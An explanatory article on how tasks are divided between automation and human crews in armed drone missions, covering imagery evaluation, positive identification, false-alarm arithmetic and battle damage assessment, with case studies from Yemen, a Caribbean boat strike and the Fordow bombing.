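# Human Judgment in Unmanned Aircraft Missions: Evaluating Imagery and Verifying Target Destruction

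## What the aircraft does itself and what its crew decides

An unmanned aircraft has no crew on board. People fly it remotely, its own software flies it, or the two share the work. Armed forces use such aircraft mainly to watch the ground for hours at a time, and some of the aircraft also carry weapons. The work on an armed flight consists of flight-level tasks and mission-level decisions. Flight-level tasks keep the aircraft airborne, on course and clear of obstacles. Mission-level decisions are judgments about the flight's purpose, such as what the camera's images show, whether to strike it, whether the strike worked and what to do next. Software already does much of the flying. People still dispute how far it should also make the mission-level decisions, as they did when an Air Force study took up the question in 1996. The two tasks that matter most in that dispute are evaluating imagery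 and verifying that a strike destroyed its target.

Designers of control stations have long distinguished what the aircraft does from what its crew decides. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, a study based on interviews with 27 specialists in unmanned systems, Cook and Smallman (2013) wrote that the Pentagon expected operators to move from monitoring vehicles and sensors to monitoring mission-level goals, tasks and status for several aircraft at once. Cook and Smallman assumed that the core work would stay the same and only how it was done would change.

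### One flight, from take-off to report

The MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, is the best-documented example. The US Air Force had about 135 Reapers in mid-May 2026, fewer than half as many as in fiscal 2022, and the production line has closed (Stassis, 2026, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans*). But an Air Force witness told Congress that the fleet was still meeting every combat requirement assigned to it (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*). The flight described below is a composite in which a Reaper finds a missile launcher, strikes it and looks at the result.

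For years a crew near the runway handled take-off, a flight-level task, over a direct radio link, then handed the aircraft to a crew in the continental United States, who flew the rest of the mission by satellite. Now the autopilot can take off and land. *556th TES successfully launch, land first Creech AFB ATLC test* (Rosado, 2021) describes a pilot who activates a pre-planned routine and monitors it. In *SLR*, an Air Force article on launching by satellite, Munguia adds that crews can also start the engine and taxi from a distant site. The automatic system still requires people to ensure safety of flight, according to a spokesperson for the wing that trains Reaper crews, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. The saving is mostly in ground personnel. Ten maintainers traveled to one exercise, whereas earlier deployments had needed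 about 55.

Flying to the search area is also a flight-level task. If the satellite link fails on the way, the Reaper can fly itself to a preprogrammed area until the crew regains control, according to *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (Bentley, 2022). This routine protects the aircraft but delays the search for the launcher.

Once there, the aircraft circles, and the best place to circle depends on what someone wants to see. *Shadow TUAV Single Operator Consolidation* (Cummings, Marquez and Visser, 2007) proposed a way to divide this job for the Shadow, a smaller reconnaissance aircraft. The operator would make the mission-level decision of where to draw a box around the target, and would state how sharp the picture had to be. Software would then handle the flight-level task of working out the best area to circle in, based on the target's characteristics, the direction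 of the sunlight, the fuel left and the limits of the camera.

When the camera finds a warm rectangle under some trees, someone has to decide what it is. This is imagery evaluation, which means working out from pictures or video what is present, what it is and what it means for the mission. If a strike is possible, the evaluation must lead to positive identification, the finding that this object is the intended lawful target. The decision to strike follows. These are all mission-level judgments. After the weapon leaves the aircraft, the process is automated again. A laser marks the target, and the missile steers toward the reflected light.

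The Reaper then returns for a verification fly-by, which an autopilot can fly. Interpreting what the pass shows is a mission-level job that produces a battle damage assessment and a re-attack recommendation. The assessment is an estimate of the physical and functional damage to the target and to the system it belongs to. The recommendation is advice to the commander on whether to strike the same target again. The crew reports, and the aircraft flies home and lands, on autopilot if the crew chooses.

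Accident data supported automating the flying early. Cook and Smallman cite an accident rate of 9.31 per 100,000 flight hours for the Air Force's three largest unmanned types, compared with 3.03 for its whole fleet. They also cite earlier research finding that human factors contributed to most unmanned aircraft mishaps between 1994 and 2003. These figures are old and cover only lost or damaged aircraft, so they do not show how well anyone interpreted the video.

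### Who the people are

A Reaper has a basic crew of two, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020). The pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission. The sensor operator runs the sensors and weapons, including daylight, low-light and infrared cameras and the laser. A mission coordinator joins them when required. The pilot's job includes both flying and making decisions, so an autopilot that takes over the flying leaves the pilot with the decisions.

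The Shadow had one operator for the aircraft and another for its payload, the camera. Cummings and colleagues studied whether one person could do both jobs and concluded that it was possible with better displays and more automation. The obstacle was target recognition, which took the payload operator's constant attention and which they called a point of workload saturation. They proposed software that would detect the infrared flash of small-arms fire, a much narrower task than recognizing targets in general.

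Many of the people who watch the video are not in the crew. An older U.S. Air Force fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System*, describes sensors that supply real-time data to "commanders and intelligence specialists at all levels". These specialists include imagery analysts, who may be at another base, watching the same video as the sensor operator.

A commander above them sets the priorities and either approves targets or delegates the approval. The commander's intelligence staff directs the collection and analysis of information and the assessment of results. A legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, counsels the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is allowed), but the commander makes the decision.

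### The targeting cycle

US forces fit all these people into one procedure, the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides it into six phases:

1. **Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.** The commander states what the strikes are for, which targets come first, and what counts as having identified one.
2. **Target development and prioritization.** Staff study the enemy's systems and their parts, and work out what kind of action on each target would serve the objectives.
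3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners compare the available means with the parts of each target that matter most.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** Particular forces, sensors and weapons get particular targets.
5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Units plan in detail and carry out the attack.
6. **Combat assessment.** Staff judge how effective the first five phases were.

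People evaluate imagery in several phases of the targeting cycle. In phase 2, analysts use it to learn what a target is and how it works, often long before any aircraft takes off to attack it. In phase 5, crews and analysts use it to find the target on the day of the attack and confirm that it is the right one. Battle damage assessment belongs to phase 6, and its result can lead to the target going through the cycle again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the phases need not run in strict order and some steps may overlap.

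How much time people have for this work depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers known targets that planners have scheduled or keep on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period, and for these phase 5 has its own cycle of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The launcher under the trees is a dynamic target, and the Air Force uses the Reaper primarily against such targets. A crew may therefore have to identify an object, get approval, strike and judge the damage in one sitting, using near-real-time pictures, which arrive soon enough to affect the mission under way.

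### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives engineers a more exact way to describe how much of this a machine does. It splits any task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. In the composite flight, some stages are much more automated than others.

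| Stage | Holding an orbit | Striking the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Instruments measure position, speed and height | The camera collects video; a person points it |
| Analyzing it | The autopilot computes the drift from the planned path | People work out what the object is |
| Deciding | The autopilot selects a correction | A commander approves the strike |
| Acting | The autopilot moves the control surfaces | A person releases the missile, which steers itself |

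Both columns describe the same aircraft at the same moment. It can fairly be called "autonomous" in flying its orbit, but not in carrying out the strike.

The point holds for newer aircraft that fly themselves far more than a Reaper does. The Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, unmanned jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Air Force has said their AI-driven software would take direction from human pilots. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave "high-level directives" in flight to one of them, the Anduril FQ-44. A rival design from General Atomics has since launched an air-to-air missile. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that testers had first flown it with inert weapons, partly to make sure that it executed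 operator commands precisely. That check tests the acting stage, and an aircraft could pass it without being able to tell a launcher from a truck.

The division of labor between crew and machine is least settled in analysis. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, described one possible arrangement at a conference in December 2026. Machines would collect data from "every sensor known to man", try to interpret it, and pass the result to the person responsible for lethal decisions. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, machines would gather the information and do most of the analysis, and a human would decide. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports Cropsey's worry that operators are already overwhelmed. He wants the choice to become largely intuitive for someone in combat, but simplifying the display means that more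 of the analysis is done before that person sees it.

The four stages are useful terms for describing automation, but they are less reliable as a theory of how people work with it. Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, go further and agree with a colleague, David Kaber, that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The table above shows the role a designer has given the human, but only observation can show how well the human will perform it.

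### In, on and out of the loop

Military debate mostly uses coarser terms. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given step until a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system takes the step with nobody approving or watching. MITRE, a US research organization, summarizes an older scale by Endsley and Kiris that makes the same distinctions. At one level the machine acts only if the human concurs, at the next the human can only veto, and at the last the human does nothing.

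Definitions of "in the loop" vary. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a paper on cooperation between people and machines in general, it means actively controlling the system, which involves much more than pressing an approval button. Under any definition, such terms only make sense for a particular step, and people who say that a weapon "has a human in the loop" often don't say which step they mean.

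Suppose that software goes through ten hours of Reaper video, discards the stretches it scores as empty, labels one object a missile launcher and sends that clip to an officer. The aircraft cannot release a missile until the officer approves. The officer is therefore in the loop for weapon release, the step closest to the concerns of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Humans are out of the loop for image analysis, because nobody watched the software sort the footage or checked the label before the clip went out. The officer may still notice that the "launcher" is a water truck. But if the software scored a real launcher as an empty field, the officer never sees it and cannot correct the mistake at the approval step. If an analyst could watch the whole video alongside the software and overrule any label, image analysis would have a human on the loop, with no change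 to how the aircraft flies.

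## Evaluating imagery while a mission is under way

Before the clip reached the officer, the software had to detect something in the video that stood out from the background, classify it as a vehicle, and determine what kind. Someone still has to identify the specific vehicle, track it as it moves, and explain what the people around it are doing. "Imagery evaluation" covers all of these tasks, and an analyst or a program can be good at one and poor at another.

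| Judgment | Question | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything of interest there? | A launcher under trees, or a warm rock |
| Classification | What kind of thing is it? | A weapon or a tool |
| Identification | Exactly which one is it? | A T-72 tank or a T-90 |
| Tracking | Is it the same one as before? | One white car among several, after a bridge |
| Interpretation | What is it doing, and why? | A militants' convoy or a wedding party |

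Analysts sometimes make these judgments in a different order. For example, they may decide that a long, thin object is a shovel because they have watched a man dig with it.

### Finding an object and naming it

Detection, classification and identification all depend on how much detail the image shows. Sensor designers estimate the resolution each task needs with a rule of thumb called the Johnson criteria. In figures listed by the imaging specialist Leachtenauer, telling a tank from a truck takes about four times the resolution needed to detect a military vehicle, and identifying the model takes about six times, or eight in a later version of the criteria. Without zooming in, a crew that can only just detect a vehicle would have to fly to about a sixth of its current distance to identify the model. Zooming in would avoid this, but the crew would lose sight of the surroundings. These multiples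 are only a guide, since Leachtenauer also cites a study in which visible and infrared images differed substantially when measured against the criteria.

Imagery analysts give each image a number based on the interpretation tasks it allows, as the Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* explains. According to the Federation's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an analyst can tell a tank such as the T-72 from a small support vehicle at level 6, but needs level 7 to tell a medium tank from a tracked personnel carrier with a turret. An analyst may therefore be able to rule out a jeep without being able to confirm that the vehicle is a tank.

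Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that identifying a vehicle as a tank is often enough for intelligence analysis, but that targeting requires knowing the model, because the difference has operational, legal and escalation implications. The Russian T-90, for example, was developed from the T-72 and looks much like it. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets imagery for the US government, wants software to do far more of the detecting, but says it needs constantly refreshed examples to tell models apart, as adversaries modify their equipment and try to deceive. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to apply software to drone video, centered on the easier job of detecting and labeling objects.

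People are harder to evaluate than tanks, if only because they and the things they carry are smaller. According to the textbook chapter *UAS Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, the main need after September 2001 shifted from photographing bases and large equipment to locating individuals and small groups. One version of the analysts' scale puts identifying a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile at level 8, higher than the level needed to tell tanks from personnel carriers, and a rifle or a shovel is smaller still. Video helps by showing movement, which a photograph can't, but that may not be enough to establish what someone is doing. An analyst who sees a man digging beside a road and correctly identifies the shovel still doesn't know whether he is clearing a ditch or burying a bomb.

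### Keeping track and explaining

Tracking fails most easily in cities. *Enabling Technologies for Small Unmanned Aerial System Engagement of Moving Urban Targets* (Funk, Bamberger and colleagues, 2012) describes the problem for aircraft and weapons of that time. Buildings and low cloud block the view, the streets are full of similar vehicles, and drivers move erratically. When the targeting sensor hands the target over to the weapon's seeker, the seeker may pick up the wrong vehicle. An aircraft can keep its line of sight by circling directly overhead, but people below may notice it and react. Even if a crew has correctly identified a car, a tracking error can leave it watching a different one.

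Identifying vehicles correctly may not establish whether the people in them are combatants, as a case from Yemen illustrates. Human Rights Watch (2014) reported that on December 12, 2013, a US drone fired four missiles at a convoy of 11 cars and pickup trucks, killing at least 12 men and wounding at least 15. US officials told reporters unofficially that the dead were militants and that the target, a wanted al-Qaeda member, was wounded but escaped. Witnesses and relatives said that the convoy was a wedding procession and that everyone in it was a civilian. The Intercept (2014) adds that the 50 to 60 guests were driving from the bride's home to the groom's village and had stopped for a flat tire.

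Both accounts could be partly true. PBS (2014) noted that Human Rights Watch acknowledged the procession "may have included members" of al-Qaeda. The US government refused to publish details of its two investigations, so nobody outside the government can say whether analysts misread the video, or read it correctly and relied on other intelligence about who was in the cars. Either way, an observer could have counted the 11 vehicles, identified every model and tracked them continuously without knowing that they were a wedding procession.

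### What near real time demands

An analyst with a satellite photograph can put it aside, ask a colleague and compare it with last month's. An analyst watching video in near real time usually has only seconds to minutes to make a judgment, and the scene keeps changing during that time. Funk and colleagues put the window for attacking some urban targets at a few minutes or even seconds. Marine drone operators who had served in Iraq told them that insurgents would typically scatter before support units arrived.

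Processing the video on board the aircraft can shorten the wait, because less data has to travel down the radio link. But if the aircraft sends only the results, nobody on the ground can inspect the data it left out.

A shortage of time also changes who makes the judgment. Under the US Joint Staff's (2015) procedure for estimating the danger to civilians before a strike, certified analysts normally make the estimate in an operations center. When a target is fleeting, aircrew or observers on the ground may make it instead, usually by voice, in what the Joint Staff calls a "degraded mode" with more opportunity for risk. Even in the formal procedure, a trained imagery analyst is asked to judge whether a nearby building is habitable only when there is time to do so. These rules may have changed since 2015, but a shortage of time would still force a trade-off between speed and care.

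More time wouldn't necessarily remove the limits of the imagery. A small aircraft may carry a light, cheap sensor that needs more passes to collect usable information. Viewing angle also matters, since a launcher seen end-on shows little of its length. The best sensor for finding a person may not be the best for recognizing one. The textbook chapter reports that medium- and long-wave infrared are said to be useful for detecting people, and visible light and shortwave infrared, in which hair appears white and skin dark, for recognizing them.

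Analysts need much information that the imagery doesn't show. Earlier surveillance can establish a "pattern of life", meaning who normally comes and goes at a place, and when. Intercepted communications may indicate that a particular man is in a particular car. Local custom can explain why a line of vehicles is driving from one village to another. The Joint Staff's method for estimating civilian harm relies heavily on such background, and explicitly leaves out unpredictable passers-by, such as a car on the road or someone walking down the street. Live video is often the only way to notice them. A crew therefore has to combine what it sees with what others learned earlier, and be ready for the two to conflict.

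### Positive identification

A person or a program can detect a launcher with only enough contrast, shape or movement to separate it from the background. Positive identification requires much more, including evidence that the target is lawful. The Joint Staff's slide briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that a defined object of attack is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The briefing assigns responsibility for it to everyone from the commander to the intelligence analyst.

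By 2015 the Joint Staff defined positive identification as derived from observing and analyzing a target's characteristics, including visual recognition, electronic signals, friend-or-foe identification systems, and biometric data. Checking whether the target was a valid military one became a separate step. The definition now mostly described the evidence for an identification, where the 2009 version had described the conclusion. A program that recognizes a vehicle from its shape and radio emissions could therefore meet much of the 2015 definition without addressing the legal part of the 2009 one.

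Positive identification requires more than naming an object correctly. A crew may correctly identify a T-72 and then learn that it belongs to a friendly force, which is why the Joint Staff also includes the tracking of friendly forces among the inputs to positive identification. Similarly, a building correctly identified as a school can lose its protection from attack if enemy forces store weapons inside, although it looks the same from the air. The evidence has to show how people are using the building, and it may come from an informant or an intercept. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on military intelligence and the laws of war, argues that a reasonable decision depends on fairly evaluating such evidence, including the credibility of its sources and methods.

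"Reasonable certainty" has no numerical threshold. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the US law of war manual, as revised in 2023, lets commanders attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The Joint Staff did require crews and staff to establish positive identification twice, during target development and again before the attack, and its method stops if they have not. In 2015, it noted that feedback from operations indicated that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets.

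### Rare targets and false alarms

Some misidentification happens because targets are rare. Suppose, with invented rates, that 10,000 vehicles pass under the cameras and 20 of them are missile launchers. A detector that flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles would flag 19 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, even though most people would call it accurate.

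- Launchers flagged: 0.95 × 20 = 19
- Other vehicles flagged: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are right: 19 ÷ (19 + 100) ≈ 16 percent

The detector rarely misidentifies a vehicle, but there are 499 ordinary vehicles for every launcher, so its false alarms outnumber its correct detections by about five to one. It is still useful because it narrows 10,000 vehicles to 119, each with a 16 percent chance of being a launcher, up from 0.2 percent. That chance is high enough to justify pointing a better camera at the vehicle, but far too low to justify attacking it.

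Suppose an analyst then checks each alarm using a different sensor, accepting 90 percent of the real launchers and 10 percent of the false alarms. About 17 launchers and 10 other vehicles remain, so 63 percent of the accepted alarms are correct, almost four times the share before the check. The share rises even though the analyst is ten times as likely as the detector to mistake an ordinary vehicle for a launcher. This is because the detector had already removed nearly all the ordinary vehicles, so launchers made up a much larger proportion of what the analyst saw.

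That result assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that a vehicle that fooled the detector is no more likely than any other ordinary vehicle to fool the analyst. Suppose that 60 of the 100 false alarms are water trucks whose long tanks look like missile tubes from above, and that the analyst is looking at the same overhead view. The analyst accepts all 60, along with 4 of the other 40. The detector and the analyst now agree on 81 vehicles, but they are right about only 21 percent of them.

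| Arrangement | Launchers accepted | Other vehicles accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Independent check | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Check fooled by the same 60 trucks | 17 | 64 | 21% |
| Analyst who approves every alarm | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The analyst in the last row adds nothing to accuracy, though the commander may feel more certain after hearing that a person has checked. Another sensor can fill the analyst's role, but it also adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes. For example, a radar that responds to metal tubes might be fooled by water trucks too.

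Even effective checking takes time and misses some launchers. The detector missed one of the 20 launchers and the independent analyst rejected two more, so three go undetected. Checking alarms cannot recover the launcher the detector missed, because it raised no alarm. At two minutes per alarm, the work would also take one person about four hours, which is too slow for near-real-time use. A commander could assign more analysts or raise the detector's threshold, but a higher threshold would miss more launchers.

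The value of a second check also depends on what it tests. In the system that Funk and colleagues tested, small "hunter" aircraft found a vehicle, and an operator judged whether it was a threat. When an armed aircraft arrived, the operator compared its video with the hunters' and confirmed that both showed the same vehicle. This comparison guards against tracking errors but not against mistaking a harmless car for a threat, because both videos would show the same car. The hunters could also film a vehicle from several angles, which helps operators identify it. For example, a water truck that resembles a launcher from above may not resemble one from the side.

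Information from outside the picture can help more than a better detector. Suppose an intercept places all 20 launchers in one valley with 200 vehicles. With the same error rates, the detector now gives 19 true alarms and about 2 false ones, so roughly 90 percent are right. But if the intercept is wrong and there are no launchers in the valley, the detector will still give about two alarms, both false, to a commander who expects to see launchers. Expectation played a part when US forces misread what they saw and killed civilians in Uruzgan in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021.

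### Perception and meaning

Detection, classification, identifying a model and tracking are mainly questions of perception. A sharper camera, a closer pass or a person on the ground could in principle settle them. Whether an object is a T-72, for example, doesn't depend on who is asking. Interpretation is mainly a question of meaning, as is the part of positive identification that concerns lawful status. If the Yemeni vehicles formed a wedding procession, the guests knew it, but a camera could record at most signs of it, because it was a fact about why they were traveling.

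People who have seen the same footage can still disagree about what it shows. On September 2, 2025, US forces attacked an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean, then killed two survivors in a further strike. CBS News' *Survivors of Sept. 2 boat strike were waving before second attack* quoted sources who said the two had been waving overhead. One source said they could have been calling for help or trying to wave off another attack. Members of Congress later watched the video. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw men "in clear distress without any means of locomotion", while Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so they could stay in the fight.

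These accounts largely agree that two men and a capsized hull were visible. They disagree about whether the men counted as shipwrecked, which no sensor could determine. Barrow (2025), in *Sen. Cotton says he has no objection to releasing video of strike*, reports that Cotton denied the men were "in a shipwrecked state", since they were sitting or standing on the hull. Representative Adam Smith, a Democrat, replied that only a tiny portion of the boat was left and that the men could not have continued any fight. Part of the dispute concerned whether there was still cocaine hidden in the hull. The admiral in command said he ordered the second attack because he believed there was, and a different sensor might conceivably have shown whether he was right.

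The Week's *Boat strike footage rattles some lawmakers* cites a CNN report that officials spent 41 minutes discussing what to do while they watched the men, so haste doesn't explain the disagreement. By Himes's account, the interpretations "broke down precisely on party lines". Politicians arguing about a strike afterwards are a poor guide to how trained analysts perform, but the case shows why interpreting a scene is harder to test than identifying what is in it. An evaluator can score a program on T-72s and T-90s because someone knows which tank was which. If the evaluator asks it whether the men on the hull were still in the fight, the score will mostly measure agreement with whoever labeled the video.

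## Verifying that a target has been destroyed

In the composite flight, the missile reaches the launcher under the trees, and the crew sees a flash and then smoke. The crew knows that the missile hit something, but not yet whether the launcher can still fire, whether the enemy can manage without it, or whether the blast hurt anyone nearby. If the crew wrongly reports success, it leaves a working launcher behind. Wrongly reporting failure may send another aircraft into danger to bomb a launcher that is already destroyed.

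### Three kinds of damage

US forces call this work combat assessment, the last phase of the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method in instruction CJCSI 3162.02A. The Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) teaches it to officers in five days.

The core of the method is battle damage assessment. An older Air Force document archived by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, divides it into three parts:

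- **Physical damage:** what the strike broke, burned or buried.
- **Functional damage:** what the target can no longer do, and for how long.
- **Damage to the target system:** how much the loss weakens the larger organization or network that the target belonged to.

Suppose a missile has bent a launcher's rails. The physical damage is moderate, but the functional damage is total until someone replaces the rails. If the enemy has 30 other launchers and fires as many missiles that night as the night before, the damage to the enemy's launch system as a whole is close to nothing. People use "destroyed" for all three kinds of damage, so two officers can disagree about whether a strike destroyed its target even when they agree on every fact.

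Assessors work in phases because the evidence arrives at different speeds. The first report is quick and often rests on one source, such as the aircraft's own video. Later reports combine more sources and cover whether the target can still function, which requires someone who knows how it works. Assessors judge the effect on the larger system the target belongs to last, and this may take days of watching what the enemy does.

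Assessors also state how confident they are, which readers easily confuse with the amount of damage. "Destroyed, low confidence" is a sensible first report on a launcher hidden by smoke. It means that the assessor's best guess is total loss and that the guess could easily change, not that the launcher is slightly damaged.

A confirmed hit does not by itself show that a target was destroyed. GAO's *Military Operations* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors on the campaigns in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, explains that the services scored their bombs differently. The Navy counted a success if the bomb struck the intended target and exploded fully. The Air Force checked whether the bomb landed within the predicted distance of the target, so a bomb could count as a miss and still do significant damage. Both services were measuring how well their weapons worked, which combat assessment calls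 munitions effectiveness and treats separately from battle damage. Munitions effectiveness also matters when planning a second strike, because a launcher that survived because of a faulty fuze needs a different response from one that survived a direct hit.

Combat assessment also includes a re-attack recommendation and a collateral damage assessment, which covers unintended damage to people and property other than the target. Staff estimate this damage before a strike and try to establish the actual damage afterwards. In September 2024 the Joint Chiefs added an interim notice on civilian harm to the method. Imagery is a poor guide to such harm because a camera can record that the house next door has lost its roof, but seldom who was inside, and a collapsed building hides the people under it.

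The wider Pentagon program on civilian harm has since shrunk. According to the Department of War's *DoW 2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026), its staff and funding remained at reduced levels at the end of fiscal 2025, and officials had not made a final decision on its scope. Assessors need time and training to follow a rule that tells them to look for civilian harm.

### Tanks, bridges and tunnels

The three kinds of damage are easy to tell apart on paper. Some common targets are more awkward.

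A tank can be destroyed and still look intact, because many anti-tank warheads drive a thin jet of metal through the armor and leave only a small hole. From a drone several kilometers up, a tank with a dead crew and burned-out electronics may look like a parked one. Conversely, a tank with a broken track and scorched sides may look destroyed, but it is still dangerous if its gun works and it overlooks a road that friendly troops need. Watching for ten minutes may help more than a sharper picture. A turning turret shows that the tank has not been destroyed, though a still one is inconclusive because the crew could be dead, gone or waiting.

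Suppose a strike destroys most of a bridge's roadway but leaves a strip along one edge. Trucks can't cross, but soldiers can, in single file. The strike probably worked if the commander wanted to stop ammunition from reaching the front, but it failed if the aim was to trap retreating infantry. An analyst can measure the gap to within a meter, but can judge functional damage only by knowing which traffic mattered, based on the objectives the commander set at the start of the targeting cycle. Damage to the system also depends on the surroundings. If trucks can use a shallow crossing two kilometers upstream, the strike may delay them by only an hour.

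If rubble blocks the entrance to a tunnel where the enemy stores missiles, the missiles are probably intact but cannot be used until someone clears the rubble or opens another entrance. A report that the site is "functionally destroyed" could become wrong within days, so it is of little use without an estimate of how long reopening the tunnel will take.

A target can lose its function without being damaged. GAO gives the example of troops who abandon a facility because bombs have fallen nearby, which removes the need to bomb it. An analyst who compared pictures from before and after would find the facility unchanged.

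Commanders know they should care about function and effects, but physical damage is much easier to count. In Iraq in 2003, according to GAO, they tried to assess how their attacks were changing the whole Iraqi system, but went back to counting destroyed targets when operations moved faster than the analysis. Software that grades damage by comparing images could make the counting faster, but it would not by itself establish whether the attack on the bridge needed to stop trucks or men.

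### What a second pass can show

A verification fly-by is a pass over a target after a strike to collect evidence of its condition. The crew may already have video of the impact, but dust and flame soon obscure the view. An aircraft can also release a satellite-guided bomb from miles away and move on to its next target, so there may be no video of the impact, in which case someone has to go back to inspect the target.

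A good second pass can show where the crater is relative to the target and which walls have fallen. Repeated explosions suggest that the strike set off ammunition or fuel, which is evidence that something valuable was there. An infrared camera can pick up a running engine, and a few minutes of video may show people towing a vehicle away or starting repairs. Video can also show that rescuers or children have arrived since the strike. For most of this, the analyst needs an image from before the strike, preferably from the same angle, because old damage looks much like new damage.

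The timing of the check is a compromise. A crew that looks immediately may see only smoke, and in infrared the fire may hide whatever is next to it. After an hour the smoke has cleared, but the enemy has had time to act. If the ground under the trees is now empty, the launcher may have driven off, or a recovery truck may have dragged away a wreck. The crew can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the aircraft circling throughout, if it has enough fuel and is not under fire.

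Viewing angle causes a different kind of error. A bomb with a delayed fuze can pass through a roof and explode several floors down, wrecking the interior but leaving only a neat hole in the roof. An analyst looking straight down may report light damage. A slanted view shows the walls and blown-out windows, but trees and other buildings are more likely to block it.

Air defenses can keep aircraft from getting a close look at a target. In Kosovo in 1999, pilots bombed from above the effective reach of Serbian air defenses. GAO notes that this height made it harder to distinguish targets, particularly when the enemy used deception, and Serbian forces made decoy tanks out of milk cartons and decoy artillery out of stovepipes. Decoys can also mislead the damage assessment, because a bomb that hits one leaves a crater and wreckage in the right place. An analyst who trusts the original identification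 may then report a tank destroyed. Another pass at the same height will probably lead to the same mistake.

Unmanned aircraft are attractive for this job because they carry no crew who could be shot down. But defenders know where the strike landed and can guess that an aircraft will come to inspect the damage. The Air Force also has far fewer Reapers than it did four years ago, so losing one to photograph a wreck is a serious setback.

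Other sources can fill some of the gaps. Troops on the ground can look inside a tank. An intercepted message may include the enemy's own list of losses. A radar that stops transmitting may have been destroyed, though its crew may also have switched it off to avoid a second missile. These sources can also mislead, but seldom in the same way as a camera.

Analysts don't always use all the intelligence sources available to them. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a 2002 exercise in South Korea in which analysts relied almost exclusively on imagery, although the simulation could generate reports from more than 50 other collection assets. Staff from the Pentagon's joint test of damage assessment, which Diehl directed, observed the exercise. Defense officials also told GAO that leaders relied too heavily on imagery and sometimes delayed progress on the battlefield until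 they had full visual confirmation.

### Fordow: damage under a mountain

The important part of Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, could not be seen from above. Crewed American B-2 bombers attacked the plant on June 21, 2025, dropping a dozen ground-penetrating bombs of 30,000 pounds each, according to American University's *What damage did the US do to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). Assessing the damage posed the same problem as after a drone strike, although the assessors had much more to work with than a Reaper crew does.

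Within days, officials disagreed about the damage to Iran's enrichment facilities. President Trump said the facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated". A person familiar with a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, told Defense One (2025) that it found the bombing had not fully destroyed the underground centrifuges used to enrich uranium. The agency labeled its finding "low confidence". An official quoted by OPB (2025) described the damage to Fordow's critical infrastructure as "limited", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "devastation underneath Fordo".

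Some of this disagreement was about words. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, a comparison of the assessments, reports that the DIA expected a setback of months and thought that Fordow's lower structures were still operational behind caved-in entrances. That resembles the blocked tunnel, with heavy damage at the surface and little lasting loss of function. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that all three nuclear sites attacked had "sustained severe damage and destruction", which could be true of the physical damage even if the DIA was right about function. Hegseth's claim was harder to reconcile with the DIA's because both were about the effect on the target system. According to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, he cited CIA, Israeli and international reports to argue that the attack had set the program back by years.

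The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, distinguished more carefully between kinds of damage. The day after the attack, it said that it could not immediately assess Fordow because the plant was underground. A day later its head, Rafael Grossi, told the IAEA board that craters were visible but that nobody could yet fully assess the underground damage. He still expected it to be very significant, given the size of the explosive charge and how sensitive centrifuges are to vibration. Ynetnews' *IAEA chief* reports that by that Thursday he was saying the centrifuges were no longer operational, while accepting that satellite images could not reveal the full extent of the damage.

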